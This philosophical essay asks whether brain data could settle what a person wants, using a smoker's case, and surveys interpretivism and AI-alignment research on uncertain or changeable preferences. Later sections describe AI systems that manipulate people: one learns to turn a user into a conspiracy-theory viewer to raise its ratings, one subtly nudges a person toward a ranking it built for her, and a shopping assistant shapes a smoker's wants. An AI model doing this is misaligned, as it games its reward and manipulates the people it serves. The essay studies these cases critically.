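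Suppose we can read Alice's program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below a half. If we find the first version, Alice seems to be after the money.

This works only if the number labeled "chance of winning" in the program really represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled. Without labels, the first program calculates a number from the cards and stays in when the number is high. We could say that the number is her estimated chance of *losing*, that she misreads poker hands completely, and that she wants to lose. The number rises with her chance of winning and falls as her chance of losing rises, so it carries information about both. A realist therefore can't show that the number is about winning by pointing out that it goes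 up when she holds good cards. The realist needs a further theory of what makes an inner state represent one thing and not the other.

Armstrong thinks that Occam's razor helps an observer choose between algorithms, because it excludes pointless extra steps, but doesn't help him label an algorithm's parts. In a diagram where observations feed into beliefs and preferences, which then feed into a part that selects actions, he could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing anything else in the diagram. He could also shrink both parts until they only pass information along, and call everything else the action selector. This resembles the account on which Ines has no wants, applied to her brain.

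To rule out such labellings, Armstrong would add assumptions about what the labels mean, such as that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. He leaves open whether a few assumptions would be enough to sort a brain into plausible parts, or whether beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a huge number of examples wouldn't separate them. That is partly a scientific question.

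One commenter on Armstrong's proposal doubted that preferences had to be a part of the system at all. The system might contain only the quantities a, b, c and d, while its preferences were

f(a, b, c, d)

for some function f that only onlookers ever calculate. Armstrong agreed that talk of preferences is a way of interpreting a system, though he thought it might turn out to be a natural way. Another commenter replied that every model is in some onlooker's head, including the decision about where a box begins and ends, so preferences pose no special problem.

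Even if this suggestion is right, brain science could still help settle what a person wants. Doctors don't find a body mass index inside the body. They calculate it by dividing a person's weight in kilograms by the square of her height in metres. Someone who weighs 64 kg and is 1.6 m tall has an index of 25 whether or not anyone does the calculation. Once we have the formula, we only need to measure her weight and height. If wants are like this, then a neuroscientist could measure a, b, c and d, and the dispute is about the formula, f.

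### Ku's rule for choosing an algorithm

June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes a program that would work out people's values so that an AI could serve them. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it, so a failure to identify someone's values couldn't be blamed on missing data. Given a brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm that has the same structure as the brain's causal processes, compresses the brain's behaviour as well as possible, and maximises charity, which includes interpreting the person as coherent and good at pursuing her ends.

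Requiring an algorithm's structure to match the brain's improves on the theorem, which treats the brain as a black box. If separate processes in Ines's brain track what helps her to stop smoking, produce her craving, and choose between the two, an algorithm with no wants would not match her brain, and neither would one that simply stored a reward for each thing she does.

The reverse of her mother's account is harder to exclude. Every state in the original algorithm has a counterpart in the reversed one, with the opposite sign and the same causal connections, and the two compress her behaviour about equally well. Charity is the only reason to prefer the original, in which Ines pursues what she wants after ten, whereas in the reversed account she frustrates it. So although the program starts with every physical fact about Ines, it can't reach an answer without charity, which is a standard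 of interpretation and not one of those facts. If we knew how to measure charity, a scan could show how charitable an account of her was, but it couldn't show that we ought to prefer the charitable one.

Realists have a good reply to this example. A desire, they can say, is by nature a state that tends to bring about its object, so a state that made Ines avoid smoking could not be a desire to smoke. We can then choose the original account without appealing to charity. The reply is weaker when applied to the disagreement between her mother and the tobacconist. They agree that craving pulls Ines towards cigarettes and judgement pulls her away, but we can't work out from the nature of desire whether the craving is part of what she wants or an obstacle to it.

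Ku combines Dennett's intentional stance with Chalmers's work on when a physical system implements a computation. As a functionalist, Ku holds that states that play the right roles are real beliefs and desires. A critic objected that those roles may depend partly on things outside the head. For example, you can't tell whether a thermostat is trying to warm a room or cool it until you know whether it controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that the simplest systems represent only their own sensory states, and that a mind represents the outside world by reasoning about what causes those states. Either way, the example gives a reason to doubt that knowledge of the brain alone would settle what a person wants. Ku's program avoids part of the problem by starting with a model of the whole world.

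### What the argument against brain data needs

Interpretivists say that Ines has whatever desires the best interpretation of her includes. The conclusion that no amount of brain data could settle what she wants requires two more premises. The first is that at least two interpretations remain tied for best given all the base facts. The second is that facts about her brain either aren't base facts or don't break the tie.

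These premises overlap. If brain facts are base facts, they can't break a tie that remains once all the base facts are fixed. The second premise adds something when a theory leaves out the brain, because a realist might otherwise hope that a brain scan could break a tie that behaviour leaves open.

Brain scans can be useful even under a theory that leaves the brain out of the base facts. Whether Ines would take the pill is a fact about her dispositions, but nobody can test it by offering her the pill, because the pill doesn't exist. The imagined neuroscientists could calculate the answer from her brain data. That data would be evidence for a base fact without being a base fact, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age.

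For Dennett, the base facts are what Ines does and would do. A complete model of her brain would therefore give an observer every base fact about her. It might well break the tie between her mother's interpretation and the tobacconist's by showing what Ines would do in situations neither of them had seen. If the interpretations were still tied, Dennett would not let more detail about her neurons decide between them, because an observer who relies on such detail has left the intentional stance. Both premises would then hold and the argument would succeed, but only for whatever the two interpretations still disagree about.

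In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree exactly about what an artefact will do but take it to be running different programs. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which cases are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which program it is really running. Similarly, Ines's mother counts the morning packet as Ines's error, while someone else might count the course. Opening the artefact and looking inside wouldn't necessarily settle the question. In the Game of Life, every cell is in plain view, but an observer still needs a scheme for matching arrangements of cells to chess moves. A scheme that works well is easy to recognise when it has no serious rival, but Dennett's point is that complete visibility doesn't guarantee that there will be only one.

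Davidson seems to give the argument its best support. In *Mental Events*, he says that someone could know the entire physical history of the world and still be unable to predict or explain a single mental event, described in mental terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* adds that, on his view, no physical facts inside or outside a person's head settle which of several adequate interpretations is correct.

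But these are separate claims. The remark about physical history follows from Davidson's view that no strict laws connect mind and brain, which he says would hold even if there were a single right way to interpret a person. The remark concerns what we could deduce, and Davidson accepted that rough generalisations linking mind and body can still be good evidence. *The Other Explanatory Gap* takes his point about norms to reveal a limit on our understanding, which is compatible with a definite connection that we can't explain.

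Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, discusses another essay, in which Davidson imagines a complete physical specification of a person. Suppes agrees that psychology can't be reduced to physics in any important sense, but thinks that Davidson holds it to a standard physics doesn't meet either. Physicists also study systems that they can't isolate, and their fundamental laws are statistical. Psychologists have statistical laws too. In one model of learning, a child who hasn't grasped a concept answers correctly with probability *p* and has a chance *c* of grasping it on each trial, after which she is always right. Her chance of a correct answer on trial *n* is

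1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹

If *p* is 1/2 and *c* is 1/5, this probability rises from 50% on the first trial to about 80% on the fifth and 93% on the tenth. Nobody can observe the trial on which she grasps the concept, but the model still makes precise predictions about her errors. If neuroscientists could link Ines's brain to her wants with comparable precision, it would be unreasonable to ignore their law because it had exceptions.

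Davidson's claim about rival interpretations is more threatening, but it too has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if a brain state fits three interpretations, a scientist could still state a law that one of the three, or whatever they have in common, is true of anyone in that state. A scan might show that Ines wants to avoid cancer and to keep her friends, without settling how she ranks smoking and stopping. But the rivals may differ in more than notation. Dennett calls Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius flawed because rival interpretations can predict different actions, while the two temperature scales never make different predictions.

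Lewis's later theory identifies desires with inner states, so on his view the second premise is false. If Ines's behaviour fits more than one interpretation equally well, the fact that she is in the state that usually makes people try to stop smoking could decide between them. The neuroscientists would have to study many brains to identify that state. They would also still need Lewis's principles about reasonable people and intelligible desires, and even then more than one interpretation might remain.

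Williams counts inner states and feelings among the base facts, so a brain scan could break ties on his theory too. But his standard sometimes determines what a person wants, as it did for the man who gave to charity. If the man's inner states fitted both of his possible motives equally well, studying his brain would not settle which one he had.

On all four theories, brain data can rule out some answers about what a person wants, by revealing dispositions for Dennett and Davidson and more directly for Lewis and Williams. But interpretivism implies that the data settle what someone wants only given a standard. This doesn't make them useless, just as scales are useful even though they settle a body mass index only given a formula. The need for a standard becomes a serious limit when acceptable standards disagree, or when one standard produces a tie.

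Realists need a similar standard. Schroeder and Arpaly can't identify desires with states of the reward system until they have said which familiar signs of desire those states should explain. They regard this identification as a hypothesis about what desire is, which discoveries could confirm or refute, whereas interpretivists think the standard makes it true that someone has the desire. On either view, a scan of Ines can't settle what she wants until someone has supplied the standard.

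### Predicting without wants, and reading everything

Two kinds of AI system make parts of this argument more than a thought experiment. One is Centaur, a language model that researchers led by Marcel Binz published in 2025. They trained it on people's decisions in a large collection of psychology experiments, and it generally predicted new participants' decisions better than existing psychological models did. Critics object that predicting what people choose doesn't explain how they choose it.

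An observer who wanted Ines's policy and had no interest in decomposing it would build something like Centaur. Its designers never had to say what any participant wanted. This is a problem for anyone who thinks we should attribute wants simply because doing so gives the best predictions, although it doesn't show that the participants wanted nothing, just as the Martians' calculations didn't show that stockbrokers wanted nothing. Dennett needs the further claim that wants belong to the best *interpretation*, or that they capture a pattern that a system like Centaur uses without labeling it.

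The other case is an artificial neural network whose owners can read every number inside it. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses characters that researchers created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each combined a language model with a plain-English file recording what the character had seen, what it had planned and what goals it had been given. One had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting the other characters, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans.

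Fodor thought that a desire is a sentence in the head that works in the right way. Here an observer can open the file, read the sentence and trace how the program uses it, but philosophers still disagree about whether the character wants to hold a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it does on interpretivist theories, because the goal explains dozens of conversations that otherwise have little in common. The character also wants to hold the party if desires are dispositions to act. But on a theory that defines desire by a disposition to feel pleasure, the character has no desires if it isn't conscious. On Schwitzgebel's view, a system with the right behaviour and no experience would be at best a borderline case of desire.

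The disagreement doesn't come from missing data about the program, although part of it concerns consciousness, and we may not be able to tell from the numbers whether a system is conscious. A realist can say that one of these theories of desire is correct and that we don't yet know which. The question about Ines is easier in that everyone accepts that she wants things. It is harder in that she has a craving, a judgement and a course she has paid for, and nobody wrote down which of them was the goal, whereas the character's designers wrote a single goal about the party in its file.

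## How can anyone serve a person whose wants are partly unsettled?

Suppose Ines asks her doctor to help her do what she really wants about smoking. If she has a definite preference between smoking and stopping that nobody has identified, the doctor has a reason to keep looking for it, by asking more questions or one day by scanning her brain. If all the facts about her fit two answers equally well, better measurement can't find a single answer, because there isn't one. Yet the doctor has to do something today, even if she only sends Ines home. A minister who wants to tax cigarettes only as heavily as smokers would want has the same problem, and so does anyone designing an AI assistant to act on Ines's behalf.

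### Acting where the interpretations agree

A cautious doctor could act only when no admissible interpretation of Ines counts against the action. Say that she can offer nicotine patches, do nothing, or get Ines's family to confiscate her cigarettes, and that three interpretations tie for best:

| Interpretation | How Ines ranks the options |
|---|---|
| She wants to stop, but hates anyone forcing her | Patches, then nothing, then confiscation |
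| She wants to stop, by force if necessary | Patches, then confiscation, then nothing |
| She wants to smoke, and would leave the patches in a drawer | Patches and nothing level, then confiscation |

Offering patches is better than doing nothing on the first two interpretations and no worse on the third, and it is better than confiscation on all three. So the doctor can offer patches without deciding which interpretation to believe. But the doctor can't rank confiscation against doing nothing this way, because Ines prefers confiscation on the second interpretation and doing nothing on the other two. Counting interpretations wouldn't settle it, because someone could split the second into three, according to which relative Ines would like to take the cigarettes, and confiscation would then win three to two.

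A realist doctor can also treat the interpretations as rival hypotheses and weigh them by how likely they are. Suppose she is 80% sure of the second, on which confiscation is worth 4 points more to Ines than doing nothing. On the other two, it is worth 10 points less. The expected gain from confiscation is then 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so she has some reason to confiscate, leaving aside Ines's right to keep her own property. If Ines's preference is indeterminate, this calculation makes no sense, because it assumes that one interpretation is uniquely correct.

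Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state a similar rule for AI systems that help people whose preferences may change. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if its expected value is at least as high as that of doing nothing, whichever of the person's possible reward functions θ we use to measure it:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

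They then search the policies that pass this test for one that none of the others can beat on one reward function without doing worse on another. For Ines's three interpretations, the rule allows patches but not confiscation.

The rule may forbid nearly everything. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings only inaction would pass. The rule also favours the status quo. If Ines's family had confiscated her cigarettes last week, the doctor would have to compare each option with leaving them confiscated, and giving them back would fail under the second interpretation. A defender can reply that a deadlock is a reason to look for more options. Patches are an example, since a doctor who had thought only of confiscating the cigarettes or doing nothing would have been stuck. Carroll and colleagues add that if a system could do nothing that is unambiguously good, its designers should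 perhaps ask whether to build it at all.

It is harder to say who decides which interpretations are admissible. Adding an interpretation can remove actions from the approved list but never add any. If someone adds that Ines is a contented smoker who would find an offer of patches insulting, patches would fail too. If the doctor had to admit every reward function that fits Ines's behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, every action would fail, because for each action at least one of those functions would rank it below doing nothing.

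So the doctor needs a standard of interpretation before she can look for agreement, and a tobacco company and a health ministry would probably propose different ones. She could publish her list and let Ines strike out any description she doesn't recognise. Ines may be wrong about herself, but she could at least see what the doctor was assuming. Some results would hold on any sensible list, since Ines doesn't want cancer on any reasonable interpretation.

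### Building a ranking from stated assumptions

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove the theorem about planners and reward functions, proposed in 2019 to construct a complete ranking for a person instead of discovering one. He would build it from partial preferences, which are comparisons in the person's own mental model between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and not being rich. The theorem concerns behaviour, so it doesn't rule out finding these comparisons, which are internal to the person. Armstrong acknowledges that the facts don't force anyone to treat them as the person's preferences.

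The method first collects partial preferences by working out how the person would answer simple hypothetical questions. It avoids long or strange questions because those might create a preference instead of finding one. It weights each partial preference by its intensity, and gives less weight to those about extreme situations. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to cases the person has never considered, and adds them up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of other preferences.

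Suppose Ines has partial preferences for the pleasure of the first cigarette, with a weight of 4, and for the company of the colleagues who smoke, with a weight of 2. Her fear of cancer, with a weight of 5, counts against smoking. The total favours smoking by 1. But she would also rather not be someone who gives in to cravings. If that wish halves the weight of the pleasure, the total favours stopping by 1. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, smoking and stopping are tied.

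Armstrong hoped that such details wouldn't matter much, because any reasonable version of the method would avoid disasters. If Ines has a strong preference against ending up alone, the method includes it and counts it against any plan that would isolate her. This is a fair reply to the worry that a constructed ranking could be wildly wrong. But it doesn't help with Ines's question, because people recognisably want both lives with smoking and lives without it, and the choice between them depends on the weights.

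Readers of the proposal raised other problems. One valued the existence of good conscious experiences but didn't know how to extend that preference to every possible physical system, since nobody knows how to tell which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this, but he thought the difficulty lay in an earlier step of the method, working out what people's concepts refer to. Another critic distrusted using preferences about preferences, because people often endorse principles for revising their values that would be disastrous if followed.

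A third reader concluded that once designers have chosen a model of people and a procedure for learning values, there are no further "actual preferences" for an AI system to check its answer against, and that the task is to model people as they want to be modelled. Interpretivists would welcome this conclusion. Armstrong preferred to say that people lack *consistent* preferences and that the system should find a good approximation to the preferences they do have.

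People may also reject the result. Armstrong expected that if an AI system told someone what she really preferred, she would almost inevitably say no. He suggested involving her in building the ranking and, if the ranking was safe enough, perhaps having the system nudge her subtly towards accepting it. A reader objected that she would trust the system less if she found out about the nudging. Citing her acceptance as evidence that the system had got her preferences right would also be circular, since the system had nudged her to accept them.

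### Protecting opportunities to choose

Robert Sugden thinks that context affects even what people believe matters in life, and he would have the minister stop trying to work out what smokers really want. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he compares his approach to choosing a pension at age 30. You can tell that a bigger pension would be better for you without knowing whether you will spend it on a cruise, dementia care, or a home for stray dogs. Sugden argues that people similarly have an interest in being able to get whatever they may come to want, even if their wants are inconsistent.

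Sugden turned this idea into a test for economic systems in *The opportunity criterion* (2004). A later version, in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden 2016), has two conditions. First, the trades that people choose must be possible together. Second, if the system doesn't allow some possible combination of trades, at least one person involved must already have a better offer, with the same goods plus more money.

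Suppose Ines has nicotine gum to spare and Joe has cash. Rules that forbid trade fail the test, because Ines might want to sell Joe a packet for £5, he might want to buy it, and neither has a better offer. Now suppose that both can trade as many packets as they like at £5 each, and that Ines chooses to sell as many as Joe chooses to buy. They can't trade at £6 or £4, but Joe has no reason to pay £6 when he can buy at £5, and Ines has no reason to accept £4 when she can sell at £5. The market therefore passes. The argument assumes that each would rather have more money, but not that either ranks gum consistently against anything else.

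If people do have consistent preferences, any system that passes the test is also Pareto-optimal, meaning nobody could be better off by their own preferences without someone else being worse off. Sugden's stronger version applies the test to every group of people, so each person can also refuse to trade and keep what they have. He proves that competitive markets pass this version too. Neither version covers how much each person starts with.

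In *Preferences versus opportunities*, Fumagalli (2022) objects that we often can't tell which of two sets of opportunities is larger. Suppose one town sells cigarettes but no patches, and another sells patches but no cigarettes. Neither town offers everything the other does, so to say which is better for Ines, we seem to need to know what she wants. Sugden replies in his response to critics that his strong criterion can be extended to compare how much opportunity different economic systems provide. That would help the minister compare whole markets, but it wouldn't help Ines choose which of two shops to live near.

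In *The limits of opportunity-only*, Dold and Rizzo (2021) argue that Sugden neglects people's capacity to find their way among their options. Ines might pay at noon for a lock that would stop her from buying cigarettes at eight the next morning. If more opportunity is always better, it is hard to see why she would want less. Sugden could say that buying the lock is itself an opportunity, and that a good market would sell her one. But at eight she may want the lock off, and Fumagalli points out that Sugden's approach relies on people identifying with their past, present and future actions. Ines regrets the morning's packet by lunchtime, so she does not obviously fit that description.

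Cass Sunstein objects that what matters most is how well people's lives go. Sugden answers that Sunstein writes as an outside judge of other people's lives, whereas Sugden himself is advising citizens about which rules they have reason to agree to. This is a good defence of his approach as a way to choose rules for a market, but it offers less to someone who has to choose for another person. An unconscious patient can't use her opportunities, and the cafeteria director gives Joe the same opportunities whether she puts cake or fruit at the front.

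### Aiming at the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should aim to meet the standards of a social role, such as that of a good assistant. They think that people form preferences from their values and reasons, and that a system which treats preferences as basic will go wrong when those preferences conflict, change or don't cover the situation.

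They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a system's outputs, a program learns to predict their comparisons, and developers train the system to score well by those predictions. The people comparing outputs are usually judging which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not reporting what they want for their own lives, so their answers are evidence about a standard that the system should meet.

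Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. But they think an assistant that helps with many parts of a person's life should not assume it knows her preferences. When a choice is hard, it should give her the information she needs and stay neutral about which option is best. It should give weight to her deeper values as well as her latest request, and let those values change without manipulating her. It may refuse to help her hurt other people.

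If Ines asked such an assistant whether to stop smoking, it could tell her how well patches work, remind her of what she has said about her health, and ask what she would miss. It wouldn't need to know how she ranks smoking against stopping, because a good assistant helps people make up their minds. If she has no ranking yet, this help may be more useful to her than a guess at one. A doctor could follow the same standard.

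But the standard seems to raise the original question again. To give weight to Ines's deeper values, the assistant has to know whether her concern for her health is one of them, and whether her enjoyment of smoking is too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that the assistant needs only a rough answer to know what to raise with her, and can leave the ranking to her. But it can't stay neutral when it has to act, as it would if Ines told it on Monday never to order cigarettes for her and on Tuesday to order some.

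Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society should set the standards collectively, with the agreement of those affected. People who disagree about what Ines wants may still agree on a rule for such cases, such as waiting an hour before carrying out the second instruction. The agreed rule would then justify the delay, and the assistant's designers wouldn't have to claim that Ines had really wanted it.

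### When the helper shapes the want

All four approaches are harder to apply when the person helping Ines can change what she wants. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from Sunstein in which an employer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers this plan and has no interest in switching, but she would have preferred a different plan if the employer had enrolled her in that one. An employer who measured success by whether Mary had the plan she preferred would count either enrolment as a success.

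In *Individual Agency in Behavioral Public Policy*, Dold argues that policymakers can't simply look for people's true preferences if people often form them while choosing. Even a question can influence the preferences people express. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately tried to change these expressed preferences so that an algorithm could learn from them more easily.

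Participants compared clips of short routes in a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. An algorithm that learns from such comparisons needs a model of how people make them. On the partial return model, people favour the route that earns more points during the clip, while on the regret model they favour the route with the better decisions.

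Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. In one clip it makes three moves the wrong way and collects two coins, for a score of −1. In the other it makes three moves straight towards the destination, for a score of −3. The first clip earns two points more, so the partial return model gives an 88% chance that someone will prefer it:

1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

But the detour leaves the vehicle nine moves away, and the best total it can now reach is 40, compared with 44 for the direct route. The regret model therefore gives only a 2% chance that someone will prefer the detour (1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.02).

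Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the scoring rules, then tried three ways of moving their answers towards one model or the other. First, they displayed each route's points (its partial return) or its regret beside it, without telling people to use the figure. The answers of the 39 people who saw points and the 43 who saw regret fitted the corresponding model better than those of the 42 who saw neither (p < 0.01 for both). Second, they trained one group of ten people to calculate partial return and another ten to calculate regret, and both groups' answers moved towards the intended model (p < 0.01). When they repeated the training but tested people on a new spaceship game, only training in partial return had a significant effect. The people trained in regret may have been tired, and untrained people's answers were already close to the regret model.

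The third method changed only the question. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards the partial return model (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers repeated that question with one group and asked another which path they preferred to start with. Neither question significantly moved people towards its intended model, but the second, meant to favour a third model, significantly moved them towards the regret model. The effects of wording are less certain than the p-values suggest, because the groups were small and the tests compared hundreds of answers from the same few people.

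The researchers say they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the reward function behind them. That is plausible in a game whose scoring rules they had just taught, but nobody has taught Ines a scoring rule for smoking. If a new question changes her answer, it may have changed how she reports a ranking she already had, or helped to create one.

Carroll and colleagues consider systems that change the preferences themselves. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into someone who wants to see more of them. Bob as he is now would rate the first exposure at −100. Once he has changed, he would rate each further one at +100. If the system counts Bob's rating at each moment, ten exposures earn it −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 points, so it learns to convert him. The researchers compare eight goals that designers could give such a system:

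| Whose ratings count | What happens to Bob, if he starts without conspiracy beliefs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The system converts him | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | The system converts him | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | It leaves him alone | If he had started as a believer, it would keep him one |
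| Those Bob would have had without the system | It leaves him alone | It can't help people to improve on how they would have changed anyway |
| Bob's at each moment, with no influence allowed | It leaves him alone | It often permits nothing useful |
| Bob's now, ignoring the future | It leaves him alone | In other cases it favours clickbait |
| Those of a Bob whom the designers choose | It depends on their choice | They have to decide which Bob is right |
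| Every possible Bob's, with doing nothing as the baseline | It leaves him alone | It may forbid everything |

Counting only someone's starting preferences doesn't even guarantee that the system will leave those preferences as they are. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves only his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is now miserable.

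Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers know every reward function the person could have and exactly what would change one into another, so better measurement can't solve the problem. They also point out that the same numbers can describe a different case, in which the influence looks welcome. For instance, someone might dislike the first few lessons in a subject that she comes to love. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the system has educated her or manipulated her.

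### Does a realist have a better reply?

A realist can distinguish discovering a preference from creating one. If Mary preferred a more generous plan before her employer enrolled her, and the default only stopped her from acting on that preference, the employer has failed her however contented she seems. An interpretivist can say much the same, because an interpretation of Mary should fit what she would have chosen last month as well as what she says today. But the interpretivist has to explain why last month's dispositions should count against this month's, whereas the realist can say that her preference never changed.

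The realist loses this advantage if Mary had no preference beforehand. In that case, her employer gave her a real preference, and keeping her in the plan satisfies it. The realist can still object to how she acquired it, but so can an interpretivist, since the objection is about what employers may do to people. Similarly, a realist can say that Bob truly wanted to avoid conspiracy theories and now truly wants to see them, but realism doesn't determine which of these wants a system should serve.

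Ties make it easier for a helper to cheat. Suppose her mother's and her tobacconist's interpretations of Ines really do tie, and a shopping assistant starts listing cigarettes first. After a few months, her behaviour fits the tobacconist's interpretation better, and the assistant can correctly say that it is giving her what she wants. It never acted against a settled preference, because she had none. A realist who thinks Ines has never ranked smoking against stopping would have to agree.

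Either philosopher could refuse to count preferences that the assistant helped to produce as evidence of its success. Someone with no stake in the result could judge the assistant by what Ines was like before it started, although the example of the poet shows that her old preferences shouldn't always take priority. Ines could also say in advance which kinds of influence she would accept. Her answer might depend on how she was asked, but the assistant's makers would have to tell her that they planned to put the cigarettes first.
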